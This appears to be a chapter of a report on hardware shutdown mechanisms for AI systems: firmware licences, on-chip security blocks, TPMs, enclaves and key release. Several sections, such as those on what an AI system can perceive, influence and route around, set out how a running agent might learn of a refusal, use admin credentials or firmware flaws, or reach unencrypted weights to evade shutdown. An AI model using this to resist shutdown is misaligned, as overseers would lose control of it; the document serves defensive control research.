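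DMTF's definition of a Redfish computer system includes related settings for whether a server keeps retrying after a failed start, whether it stops at a fault, and whether it may start without a trusted module (a security chip covered later). These settings hold only until somebody changes them or replaces the firmware that implements them.

Secure boot guards against replacement of the firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before running the code. Each stage of the start-up can then check the next. The chain begins with a root of trust, which everything else has to rely on because, as Regenscheid notes, nothing can detect its misbehaviour. Manufacturers therefore either make it unchangeable or verify every change to it.

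Secure boot helps a shutdown last by ensuring that any check or lock in the signed firmware is still there after a restart, but it does not keep the server off. An unmodified server passes every signature check, starts normally and can load the weights again.

A signature also stays valid after the manufacturer releases a newer version. If the new release adds a shutdown feature, a device that checks only the signature will still accept the previous release, which lacks it. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only increase, and the device rejects any firmware whose version number is below it. The protection begins only after someone raises the counter, which is a separate step from installing the new release.

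SP 800-193 sets these measures in a wider scheme of protection, detection and recovery. Protection means that a device accepts only updates whose source it has verified. The draft treats authorisation as a separate step, in which the machine's owner decides whether to install an update that the manufacturer has vouched for as genuine. The scheme also covers "critical data", the settings a device needs in order to stay secure. Only an administrator should be able to change these settings, through interfaces that the firmware controls. If a shutdown depends on a power-restore policy, the same restrictions should apply to that policy.

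Detection means checking code and critical data for corruption, and recovery means restoring a good copy. Regenscheid allows for automatic recovery but observes that some operators prefer a manual process, in which an administrator learns of the problem and decides what happens next. Recovery can conflict with a shutdown because its purpose is to get the machine working again, and overwriting firmware can destroy evidence of an attack. Both are reasons to prefer the manual process after an AI incident. The draft also has a fail-closed option, in which a device that detects corruption but cannot repair it may refuse to operate and so prevent the whole server from starting.

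### A licence that firmware checks

These protections help establish that a server is running the right code, but none of them establishes that anyone still wants it to run. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) adds that condition through a licence, a signed permission that a chip uses up as it computes. The Center for a New American Security and RAND had described the idea in January 2024, and Petrie worked out a version that manufacturers could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update.

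In the main version, each licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and the regulator's signature. The chip handles it in four steps:

1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key is part of the signed firmware, so nobody can swap it without breaking the manufacturer's signature.
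3. If everything matches, the firmware records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter. Otherwise the chip reports that it has no licence and refuses to compute.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Recording used licences takes secure memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. An alternative version doesn't need this record. When the chip starts, it generates a request containing a one-time random number (a nonce). The owner forwards the request to the authorizer, the authorizer signs a permission for that number, and the firmware checks the signature before it enables computing. An old permission won't work because it was signed for a different number.

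Petrie estimates that a manufacturer could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100, a widely used accelerator, already has the necessary security features, but it does not specify how much secure memory is free. Owners of chips already sold would need a reason to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making warranties and easier export approval depend on it.

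### One renewal in the two-site deployment

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 2 gigahertz, or 2 × 10^9 cycles a second, that lasts 500,000 seconds, a little under 5.8 days. The example deployment has 512 accelerators, and each needs its own licence. With the random-number version, a cycle could go like this:

| Time | What happens | Allowance left on each chip |
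|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:55 | The servers start, and 512 chips each generate a random number | None |
| Monday, 09:00 | The authorizer has signed 512 licences, the firmware has checked them, and computing begins | 10^15 cycles |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | The company asks for the next round early, to leave a margin, and the authorizer refuses | About 6.5 × 10^14 cycles |
| Sunday, 03:53 | The meters reach zero, and all 64 instances stop | None |

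If the authorizer had agreed, each chip would have received a licence for a new number of cycles and kept running past Sunday. The refusal stops both sites without anyone entering either building, but it takes almost 91 hours. The allowance is a number of cycles with no expiry date, so a chip running at half the speed would last twice as long.

Shorter licences would make a refusal take effect sooner. A one-hour licence would last 7.2 × 10^12 cycles, and the company would need 12,288 of them a day, compared with about 90 a day under the longer licence. Software could manage that number, but a network failure of little more than an hour would halt the service. For this reason, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), a later proposal that moves the licence check from firmware into the chip's circuits, recommends validity periods of days.

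In Petrie's firmware design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. If the company's administrators order all 64 controllers to cut the power on Wednesday morning, the instances stop at once. If someone later restarts the servers, the 512 chips still can't resume work without new licences, which the authorizer is withholding. In the main version of the design, the stop may not last, because a chip may have spare licences in memory and resume without contacting anybody.

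The arrangement's security depends on its signing keys. Anyone who stole a regulator's key could issue licences, so Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

Physical tampering is the weakness the proposals discuss most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends licensing firmware as a supplement to export controls, says that such measures are not intended to be perfectly secure. Petrie's later paper calls the firmware version the fastest to deploy but potentially vulnerable to sophisticated physical attack. Both concern human adversaries, such as smugglers who possess the chips. An AI system would need human help to tamper with a chip physically. Errors in the firmware's code are probably the greater concern for stopping the system itself, because software may be able to exploit them.

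### What an AI system can see and change at this level

Operators usually run an instance inside a container, an environment that gives a program its own files and limits its access to the rest of the machine. The instance can therefore normally detect very little of this layer, and it cannot detect the management network at all. A forced power-off ends the instance without warning, while a graceful shutdown first notifies programs so that they can save their work.

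The licence exchange is easier to observe. Requests and permissions pass through the owner's ordinary software, so an agent with access to that software could learn of Wednesday's refusal nearly four days before the chips stop. An authorizer who expects the system to react badly would have a reason to combine the refusal with an immediate power-off.

An AI instance's influence over the management controller depends mostly on its credentials. Running in a container gives the instance no authority over the controller, but an administrator's password lets it power servers on as well as off. An agent that a company uses to maintain its servers may legitimately hold such a password. A flaw in the firmware can have the same effect as a password. CISA (2025) added a serious management-controller flaw to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

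The NSA (2023), in joint guidance with CISA, warned that these controllers can be misused to disable a server's other security features. The two agencies recommend strong credentials, regular updates, integrity monitoring and a separate network for the controllers. These measures are ordinary, but CISA found that organisations often overlook them. The SP 800-193 draft requires manufacturers to prevent software running under the operating system from interfering with the roots of trust, and to ensure that firmware treats any input from that software as untrusted.

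For some sensitive changes, the draft also describes "unambiguous physical presence", which is proof that a person is at the machine, for example through a dedicated button. Malware cannot imitate a properly designed check, and a remote console does not satisfy it. Staff could press a button on each of 64 servers before a restart, but they could hardly do so in a data center with tens of thousands. Regenscheid accepts that large operators may authorise changes remotely instead, in which case authorisation again depends on credentials.

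An order to force servers off has to reach all 64 of them, or the orchestrator will replace the lost instances on the servers still running. A licence refusal covers all 512 chips together, provided each has the new firmware and a raised rollback counter. The computer the agent rented from a cloud provider keeps running unless its chips need a licence from the same authorizer.

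## Off-switches built into the chip

Under the firmware licence, a single program on each chip controls whether the chip may compute, so one error in that program could unlock the chip. Petrie's later proposal, from September 2025, replaces the program with thousands of small circuits spread across the accelerator. Each circuit, called a security block, performs an operation that the chip needs for its ordinary work, but only with recent permission. The proposal gives a design and estimates but no measurements from a working chip.

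### Inside a security block

A block can control a trivial operation. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that uses the first bit of a data packet's address to send the packet left or right. Another block might handle part of the chip's addition. The rest of the chip must depend on the operation, so that a few misdirected packets or wrong sums spoil the whole computation.

Each block keeps its own count, the usage allowance, and follows four rules:

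1. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on.
2. A valid licence raises it by a set amount.
3. Every operation the block performs lowers it by one.
4. At zero, the block stops performing the operation.

A block requests its licence much as the random-number version of the firmware does, by sending a fresh nonce for the authorizer to sign. It generates the nonce from electrical noise and checks the signature against a public key built into the chip's wiring, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. The nonce has 128 bits, so an accidental repeat is very unlikely. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewing twice a day for five years, would use about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one would then be roughly 1 in 10^25.

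Petrie made the block a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected from the internet, and in an unknown place. Such a chip will not receive new approvals either, so it eventually stops working.

With 10,000 blocks on each of its 512 accelerators, the two-site deployment would have 5.12 million separate counters. A small controller on each chip could collect the nonces and return the licences. The controller needs less protection than the blocks, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, which corresponds to a chip with several hundred blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny compared with a set of model weights, but Petrie expects that operators of data centers cut off from outside networks may still worry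 about data leaking out this way.

### Why numbers favour the defender

The blocks add little to a chip's transistor count because each is small. Most of a block is a circuit that checks signatures with the widely used Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). A compact version of this circuit has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add 0.5%.

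That percentage is a share of the chip's transistors. It equals the share of the chip's area only if the blocks are packed as densely as everything else, and it doesn't include the designers' time. Petrie concedes that fitting thousands of extra circuits among the existing ones could complicate the chip's layout, and that a faulty block could stop a legitimate user.

An attacker has to get past nearly every block on a chip while leaving the ordinary circuits next to them working, whereas in most of computer security the attacker needs to find only one mistake. Even if an attacker could defeat any one block 99.9% of the time without doing damage, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Success on one chip would not help unlock the next.

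The calculation holds only if the attempts succeed or fail independently. Having 10,000 identical blocks gives no more protection than having one against a design error, which they all share, or a stolen key, since they all accept a licence signed with it.

To guard against shared design errors, Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. One variant has no random number generator and builds its nonces from an identity number and a counter in write-once memory; daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 bits. Another replaces the public key with a secret key that the block shares with the authorizer. A third uses no cryptography. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, from positions that the block picks at random. Petrie allows for about 100 such licences in five years, which would reveal at most half of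 the secret.

### Tamper resistance

People who hold a chip can open it, so designers of secure hardware have to plan for physical attack. A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a sealed case or a brittle coating, shows afterwards that someone has broken in. A tamper-responding enclosure contains sensors and reacts at once, usually by erasing the secret keys inside so that the intruder can't get them.

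NIST's standard for equipment that performs cryptography and guards keys, FIPS 140-3, sets four levels of security. Their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases keys immediately, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

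Erasing keys does little for Petrie's main design, because its blocks hold only a public key, which anyone may read. The nearest equivalent is to reset the allowance to zero, and Petrie suggests adding detectors that do this when they sense interference. The variant with a shared secret key does have a secret to erase, but a block that loses its key can never check another licence, so a false alarm could permanently ruin a very expensive accelerator.

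The FIPS levels matter more for the authorizer, which holds the private signing keys. Petrie recommends storing these keys in certified hardware security modules, which are tamper-protected devices made for key storage.

For the chip itself, the paper pairs each class of attack with countermeasures:

| Class of attack | Published countermeasures |
|---|---|
| Fault injection | Thousands of separate circuits, checks at random times, detectors that reset the allowance |
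| Circuit editing | Very small features, security transistors placed right beside the essential ones, duplicate counters |
| Extraction of secrets | No secret on the chip, or a different one in every block |
| Tampering during design or manufacture | Audits of the design, and imaging of a sample of finished chips |

Nobody has tested these countermeasures together on a real accelerator, so the case for them is theoretical. The case seems strongest for attacks that someone must repeat on each block. A backdoor inserted during design could affect every block of every chip, and the defence against it depends on how thorough the auditors are.

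### Cryptography that nobody can update

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Each company made its discovery independently. According to both, the flaws do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and did not mention chips.

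ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, so the companies' assurance about those standards does not cover it. But the announcement is not evidence that ECDSA, or Petrie's design, is broken.

An algorithm built into silicon is hard to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They can do that because most of their cryptography is software. A security block, by contrast, has its algorithm and public key in its wiring, so if either fails, the owner has to replace the chip. A manufacturer can update firmware, but the ability to change the code also makes firmware easier to attack.

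Petrie lists weak cryptography among the threats and wants some blocks to use quantum-resistant algorithms and others not to. On such a chip, someone who could forge ECDSA licences would satisfy only the ECDSA blocks, and the others would still run down to zero. This mixture now seems much more necessary than it may have in 2025. However, the estimate of 40,000 transistors is for an ECDSA block, and Petrie gives no estimate for a post-quantum one.

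### From stolen chips to authorized ones

Petrie aims to prevent people who have the hardware from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. The main opponent is a secret project with a billion dollars and expert engineers. The harder case is a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them.

An AI system in a commercial data center is in nearly the opposite position. It can't physically open a chip, but the chips it runs on already have permission to operate, and the owner's software routinely renews it. Much of the tamper resistance is therefore irrelevant while people control the building. Software might still attempt one of the attacks Petrie considers, which is to find work the chip can do without passing through any block. The countermeasure is to audit the layout to ensure that every path passes through several blocks.

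An authority can still use the blocks to stop an authorized system by refusing the next licence. But a licence covers a chip and whatever runs on it, so the authority cannot stop an agent without also stopping a hospital's work on the same accelerators. Petrie suggests that later versions could tie a licence to particular weights or approved workloads, and could keep a tamper-resistant record of what each chip has done. Either change would make the mechanism far more useful against a misbehaving model, but both remain ideas for future work.

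Refusal would take days to stop the system, as with the firmware licence, so an operator who needs to stop it quickly also has to cut the power. The blocks then keep the system stopped, which may be their more valuable function because servers restart so easily.

An instance of the AI system ordinarily has no reason to have access to the counters, and a chip could hide them from the programs it runs. But an agent with the right access could see the exchange of requests and licences as easily as in the firmware design.

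No output of the model can rewire a circuit, so the weak points are outside the chip. The authorizer has to learn that something is wrong, decide to refuse authorization, and keep control of the signing keys. Petrie does not specify who the authorizer should be, but mentions domestic regulators or a group of countries under an international agreement. Besides the joint signatures of the firmware design, Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. Because the public key is in the wiring, no update can transfer the authorizer's role to someone else, even if a thief copies the private key or the public loses confidence in whoever holds it.

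Running the system on a chip without security blocks is enough to bypass the mechanism, and no accelerator in use today has these blocks. Petrie expects new hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace existing chips. If site A had the new chips and site B kept its current ones, a refusal would stop the 32 instances at site A but not the 32 at site B.

### Should chips have kill switches?

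In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in AI hardware. Ho argued that most safety work is done in software and assumes that somebody can still shut off the machine. Ho wanted the hardware itself to guarantee this, in case a model deceives its operators.

A month earlier, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, had rejected off-switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." NVIDIA published the post in English and Chinese, for audiences in Washington and Beijing. A US bill introduced in May 2025 would have required tracking technology in chips and, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, left room for remote kill switches later. Chinese regulators had just summoned the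 company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports.

Reber argues that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hostile actors would try to exploit. The same company's GPUs work in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so misuse could do great harm. Reber cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government access through keys held in escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. Reber also argues that customers won't trust American hardware if someone else can turn it off, and compares such hardware to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

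The security argument applies only weakly to the circuit in Petrie's design, because its thousands of independent blocks are very far from a single point of failure. The signing keys are much closer to one, but stealing them would not have the effect Reber fears, since a thief could use them to issue licences and keep chips running. To turn other people's chips off, an attacker would have to block the licences or destroy every copy of the keys. Petrie treats both as serious threats and proposes encrypted backups in several places, licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite link or on storage devices carried by hand. These protections would help, but NVIDIA's customers would still depend on an office they do not control.

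The comparison with Clipper is also imperfect. Whoever held Clipper's escrowed keys could read private messages, while a licence key can only grant or withhold computing time. Much of Reber's anger is at secret access, whereas Petrie's blocks would be publicly known and open to outside inspection. But Petrie accepts that outsiders could trust the blocks only after detailed investigation of their design, manufacture and keys, and Clipper shows that such an investigation can turn out badly.

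No switch designed to enforce export controls can fully answer the argument about trust, because it would be useless if an unauthorized owner could disable it. Ho, however, is worried about a model that its own operator wants to stop, and for that purpose the operator could hold the keys. NVIDIA accepts features that users control and know about, so an operator-held switch might satisfy both companies. It would raise fewer fears of misuse by a government or a manufacturer, but it would do nothing about an operator who refuses to use it.

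### What Congress is about to require

The Chip Security Act, the bill that prompted NVIDIA's refusal, is now close to becoming law, but as a tracking measure. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Politico called this a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). By 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the defence bill's final text, and Congress had not passed the bill.

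The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 requires much less than an off-switch. Exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps verify whether they have gone somewhere they shouldn't. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible on the day the law took effect. Inspections would qualify, but security blocks are unlikely to, since they exist only as a design.

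Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let a smuggler move chips before the inspector arrived. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes location verification as a way for regulators to determine where chips are so they can enforce export controls, but neither inspections nor location verification stops a chip from computing.

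Industry's objections have since weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

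On 30 November NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg saw a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The company has announced no similar change on kill switches. In an emergency, such records could show the authorities which buildings hold the chips they want stopped, but someone at each building would still have to stop them.

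## Security chips and enclaves: proving what runs and withholding keys

Besides the location of a chip, someone planning a shutdown needs to know what software the chip's server is running and whether that software still has its intended shutdown features. Two technologies already on sale provide evidence about the software. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that records what software a machine started and protects keys. An enclave is a hardware-protected area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. If a server has only encrypted weights, either technology can also prevent it from running the model by withholding the decryption key.

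### How a TPM records what started

The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, the industry specification for these chips, reached version 185 in March 2026. The design centres on platform configuration registers (PCRs), small memory slots that each hold one hash. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256), and changing one bit of the input gives a completely different value.

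Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only "extend" the register:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the hash of the item to be recorded, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain how "measured boot" uses this operation. From the moment the power comes on, each piece of code hashes the next piece and extends a PCR with the result before running it. Suppose a server at site A starts its firmware, then a bootloader, then the operating system, whose hashes are f, b and k. The register starts at zero and goes through three values:

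1. H(0 ‖ f)
2. H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ b)
3. H(H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ b) ‖ k)

The final value depends on all three pieces and their order. If someone has replaced the bootloader, the register holds the wrong value after the second step, and nobody could feasibly find a later extension that restores the approved value. Osborn and Challener treat the hash function as one-to-one. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but nobody has published a practical way to find two such inputs for SHA-256.

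Secure boot would refuse to run the altered bootloader, while measured boot runs it and keeps a record. Software can use this record to seal a key by giving the TPM the key and a list of PCR values. The TPM then returns the key only while the registers hold those values. Disk encryption on many laptops works this way. The record can also be used for attestation, in which the TPM signs its PCR values so that a remote computer can compare them with an approved list. The signature also covers a nonce from the remote computer, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls "qualifying data".

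A TPM only responds to commands, so it does not stop a running program. If its registers (PCRs) show unapproved software, it will sign that evidence while the software keeps running. Once it has released a sealed key, the key is in the server's memory and the TPM can't take it back. The PCRs also record only what the server loaded, so if an attacker takes over an approved program an hour after it starts, the values from start-up stay the same.

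### Enclaves on processors and accelerators

Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines (VMs), each with its own operating system. Software called the hypervisor creates the VMs and shares out the hardware among them. It can ordinarily read the memory of every VM, so customers have to trust the cloud company's administrators. Confidential computing is meant to remove most of the need for that trust. An Anthropic paper on confidential inference quotes the industry's definition, the protection of data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (another name for an enclave).

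AMD built its version in three stages. In 2016 it gave each VM its own encryption key, so that a hypervisor reading the VM's memory gets only encrypted data. In 2017 it extended the encryption to the processor's registers. AMD (2020) then introduced SEV-SNP, which also protects integrity, so that a VM reading a private page of memory gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. To enforce this, the processor records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page in a table and lets only that owner write to the page. In its threat model, AMD trusts its own chip and firmware and the VM itself, and treats everything else as malicious, including the hypervisor, the device drivers and the other VMs.

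Intel's equivalent is TDX, which calls a protected VM a "trust domain". *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how attestation works there. Software in the domain requests a report on the platform's configuration and the measured software, and a separate Intel enclave signs the report for a remote checker. The signature shows that the hardware is genuine, but customers still have to decide whether the software in the report is acceptable. The assessment, which Google carried out with Intel, found five vulnerabilities. Intel has since fixed them, and Google saw no sign that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

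A large model's weights sit mostly in the accelerators' memory, so protecting the processor alone is not enough. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can join an enclave on an AMD or Intel processor. The driver inside the VM and the firmware inside the GPU agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them. In a server with eight GPUs, Blackwell also encrypts the direct links between GPUs, which the older Hopper generation leaves unencrypted. Programs may use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Intel recommends checking the processor and the GPU together, because the processor's enclave establishes trust in the GPU.

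A server's management controller can normally inspect almost everything in the machine. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPU blocks the controller from any path that could reveal a customer's data and gives it only general information about the card's health.

### Secrecy and integrity without availability

Enclave makers promise secrecy and integrity but not availability, which security engineers usually also want. AMD states that a malicious hypervisor can always keep a VM from running. Intel says that protecting a trust domain from denial of service by the hypervisor is not an objective of TDX. Swidowski and colleagues explain that this is because the host can withhold the resources the domain needs. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the server operator can still power off the machine, block its network or refuse to launch the VM.

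In security terms, an operator who stops an AI system is carrying out a denial-of-service attack on it, so this gap helps the operator. Two of the vendors also explicitly protect the operator's ability to stop the system. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor, for instance with a timer interrupt, and can end a VM without the VM's cooperation. Intel gives trust domains no power to deny service to the hypervisor. An operator can therefore end an instance in an enclave as easily as any other, and the EPO button and the management controller's forced power-off work as before. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that encrypt the VM's and GPU's memory are temporary and disappear when the operator tears down the VM or resets the GPU.

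### Withholding the model's key

A company could seal the key to its weights in each server's TPM. This would stop a thief who copied the files from using them, but it would be of little use for a shutdown, because the TPM would release the key every time the approved software started. For someone to be able to withhold the key, it has to come from somewhere other than the server's own TPM.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out such an arrangement for a model's owner who runs it on another company's servers and wants to prevent theft. It works roughly as follows:

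1. The owner builds the VM's software, encrypts the weights, and gives the key to a key-release service, with a policy on which machines may have it.
2. The server's operator starts the VM, which at this point has only the encrypted weights.
3. A verifier sends a nonce, and the VM returns evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software, tied to that nonce.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values and rejects anything out of date, unexpected or missing a security feature.
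5. The service sends the key into the VM over a secure channel. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering requests.

This also protects any shutdown features in the VM's software. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* notes that a change to the bootloader, the drivers or the inference server changes the measurements. So someone who removed a monitor from the software would not get the key until the owner approved the new version.

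The owner can stop the model from starting by disabling the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls this "emergency disablement" and applies it to approved workloads as well as suspect ones. It requires a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. Many EPO buttons lack at least one of these. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the owner disables the key and decryption must fail "during boot or startup". The arrangement is fail-closed because a VM that starts while the key service is down also gets no key.

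The server's operator can't overrule the refusal. NVIDIA lets operators relaunch or replace a VM to restore service, but the new VM has to go through attestation and request the key again.

### When the refusal takes effect

Suppose all 64 servers in the two-site deployment run their instances in enclaves and get the key from one service. If the company disables the key, all 64 instances keep answering requests, because each has already decrypted the weights and no longer needs the key. Disabling the key affects an instance only when it restarts and has to request the key again.

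How long that takes depends on how often instances restart for ordinary reasons such as crashes and updates. If each restarts once a week on average, at random and independently of the others, about 64 × e^(−t/7) will still be running after t days. The table compares this with a one-hour lease, a permission that expires unless the key service renews it, and with forcing the servers off immediately after disabling the key. It assumes that lease renewals are spread evenly over the hour.

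| Time since the company disabled the key | Key disabled only | One-hour lease | Key disabled, then servers forced off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 64 instances | 63 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 64 | 32 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 week | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the last instance would stop after about 33 days on average, so disabling the key is a poor way to stop a service quickly. An operator could keep the service running even longer by postponing updates.

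A lease turns the key into a dead man's switch. When the lease runs out, software inside the enclave has to erase the key and the weights from memory. Attestation can show that this software was present when the VM started. NVIDIA's published flow releases the key at start-up and includes no lease. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*, a guide for a system that trains models across several organisations, describes something closer to a lease, in which attestation maintains "continuous" trust between the participants. A one-hour lease would be as vulnerable to outages as a one-hour chip licence.

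As with a chip licence, refusal probably works best with a forced power-off, as in the table's last column. If site A's servers restart by themselves when the power returns, they can't read the encrypted files. The company should disable the key before it cuts the power, because otherwise the orchestrator may start replacements that can still obtain it. Re-enabling the key later restores the service, but destroying every copy of it would amount to deleting the weights.

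### Protecting the switch, or hiding the workload

The program that receives alarms and renews the leases could run inside an enclave. An AI workload elsewhere on the same server could not read that program's keys or change its code, even if it gained administrator rights on the host. A regulator could check remotely that the company had started the approved version.

The program and the workload would have to be in separate enclaves, because the protection surrounds a whole VM and does little to separate the programs inside it. NVIDIA says confidential computing does not protect against vulnerable inference code within the VM. The TDX version that Google assessed can nest smaller VMs inside a trust domain, which is one way to separate the program from the workload. But nesting and live migration together account for most of the roughly 35,000 lines of code that Intel has added since TDX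 1.0, and more code usually contains more mistakes.

Enclaves don't guarantee availability, so a workload that had taken over the host could refuse to run the shutdown program's enclave. If the program is meant to send a stop command, the command never goes out and the workload continues, whereas if it is meant to renew a lease that the workload needs to run, the lease expires and the workload stops. A shutdown program in an enclave should therefore be fail-closed.

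When the workload runs in the enclave, the same protection can keep its operators from seeing what it does. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, operators receive measurements such as throughput, response times and GPU use, but no prompts, responses or weights. Someone watching those figures at site A would see a busy server whether the agent was summarising invoices or attacking a hospital's network. A monitor like OpenAI's, which reads the model's chain of thought, could not run on the host, because NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component with access to prompts or responses to be inside the attested boundary.

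How much this matters depends on who controls the software in the enclave. An enclave seems worth having for a company that runs its own model. The company can put a monitor inside and use attestation to prove to outsiders that the monitor is there. NVIDIA also offers AI labs an arrangement in which the enclave excludes only the owner of the building and machines, while the lab's own host software and administrators remain trusted.

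A cloud provider that rents machines to strangers has just as strong a shutdown point, but the trigger and the decision are weaker. If the agent in the example had rented a confidential VM, the provider could end it at any moment but couldn't look inside to see whether it should. It would have to rely on complaints, billing records and the destinations of network traffic, and might shut down a legitimate program, such as a hospital's, by mistake. Attestation wouldn't settle the question even if the customer shared the evidence, because the same approved software can do harmless or harmful work.

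### What the AI system can perceive, influence and route around

A running instance receives no signal when the owner disables its key, though with a lease it might notice that a renewal had failed. NVIDIA's design sends every key-release decision to the operator's security logs. Companies increasingly have agents read such logs, so an agent with that job could learn of a refusal before any instance had stopped. If the shutdown program has its own enclave, the workload can't see inside it, but a workload with access to the host could still see whether the program was running and how often it sent messages.

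The model cannot forge the processor's or the TPM's signature unless the cryptography fails or a signing key leaks. Software that tampers with a PCR can only extend it, which is more likely to lose the key than to obtain it. The policy is easier to influence, because anyone with administrator credentials for the key service can re-enable the key or approve different software. NVIDIA says its design does not cover the threat of a compromised key-release administrator. A lease is also weaker if the software enforcing it shares a VM with the workload, because a flaw in the inference code could then put both at risk.

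Researchers published physical attacks on current enclaves in 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds to one such report but offers no mitigation, because the attack is outside the published threat model. The shutdown program and the key to the weights would both be exposed to anyone with such physical access to the server.

The simplest way around a withheld key is an unencrypted copy of the weights. The company that trained the model must have had one at some point, and old checkpoints or backups may remain on servers that never request a key. A second key service is another way around it. If site B has its own key service so that it can restart when site A is down, the company has to disable the key at both sites. Otherwise, the orchestrator can keep replacing instances at site B.

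## The orchestrator: stopping the jobs

An orchestrator that keeps replacing instances at site B is doing what its operators installed it to do. An operator who gives the shutdown order to the orchestrator can stop the work and leave the machines on for everyone else.

Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator that Google released in 2014, is a good example because its documentation is public and many companies run it, including OpenAI and Hugging Face.

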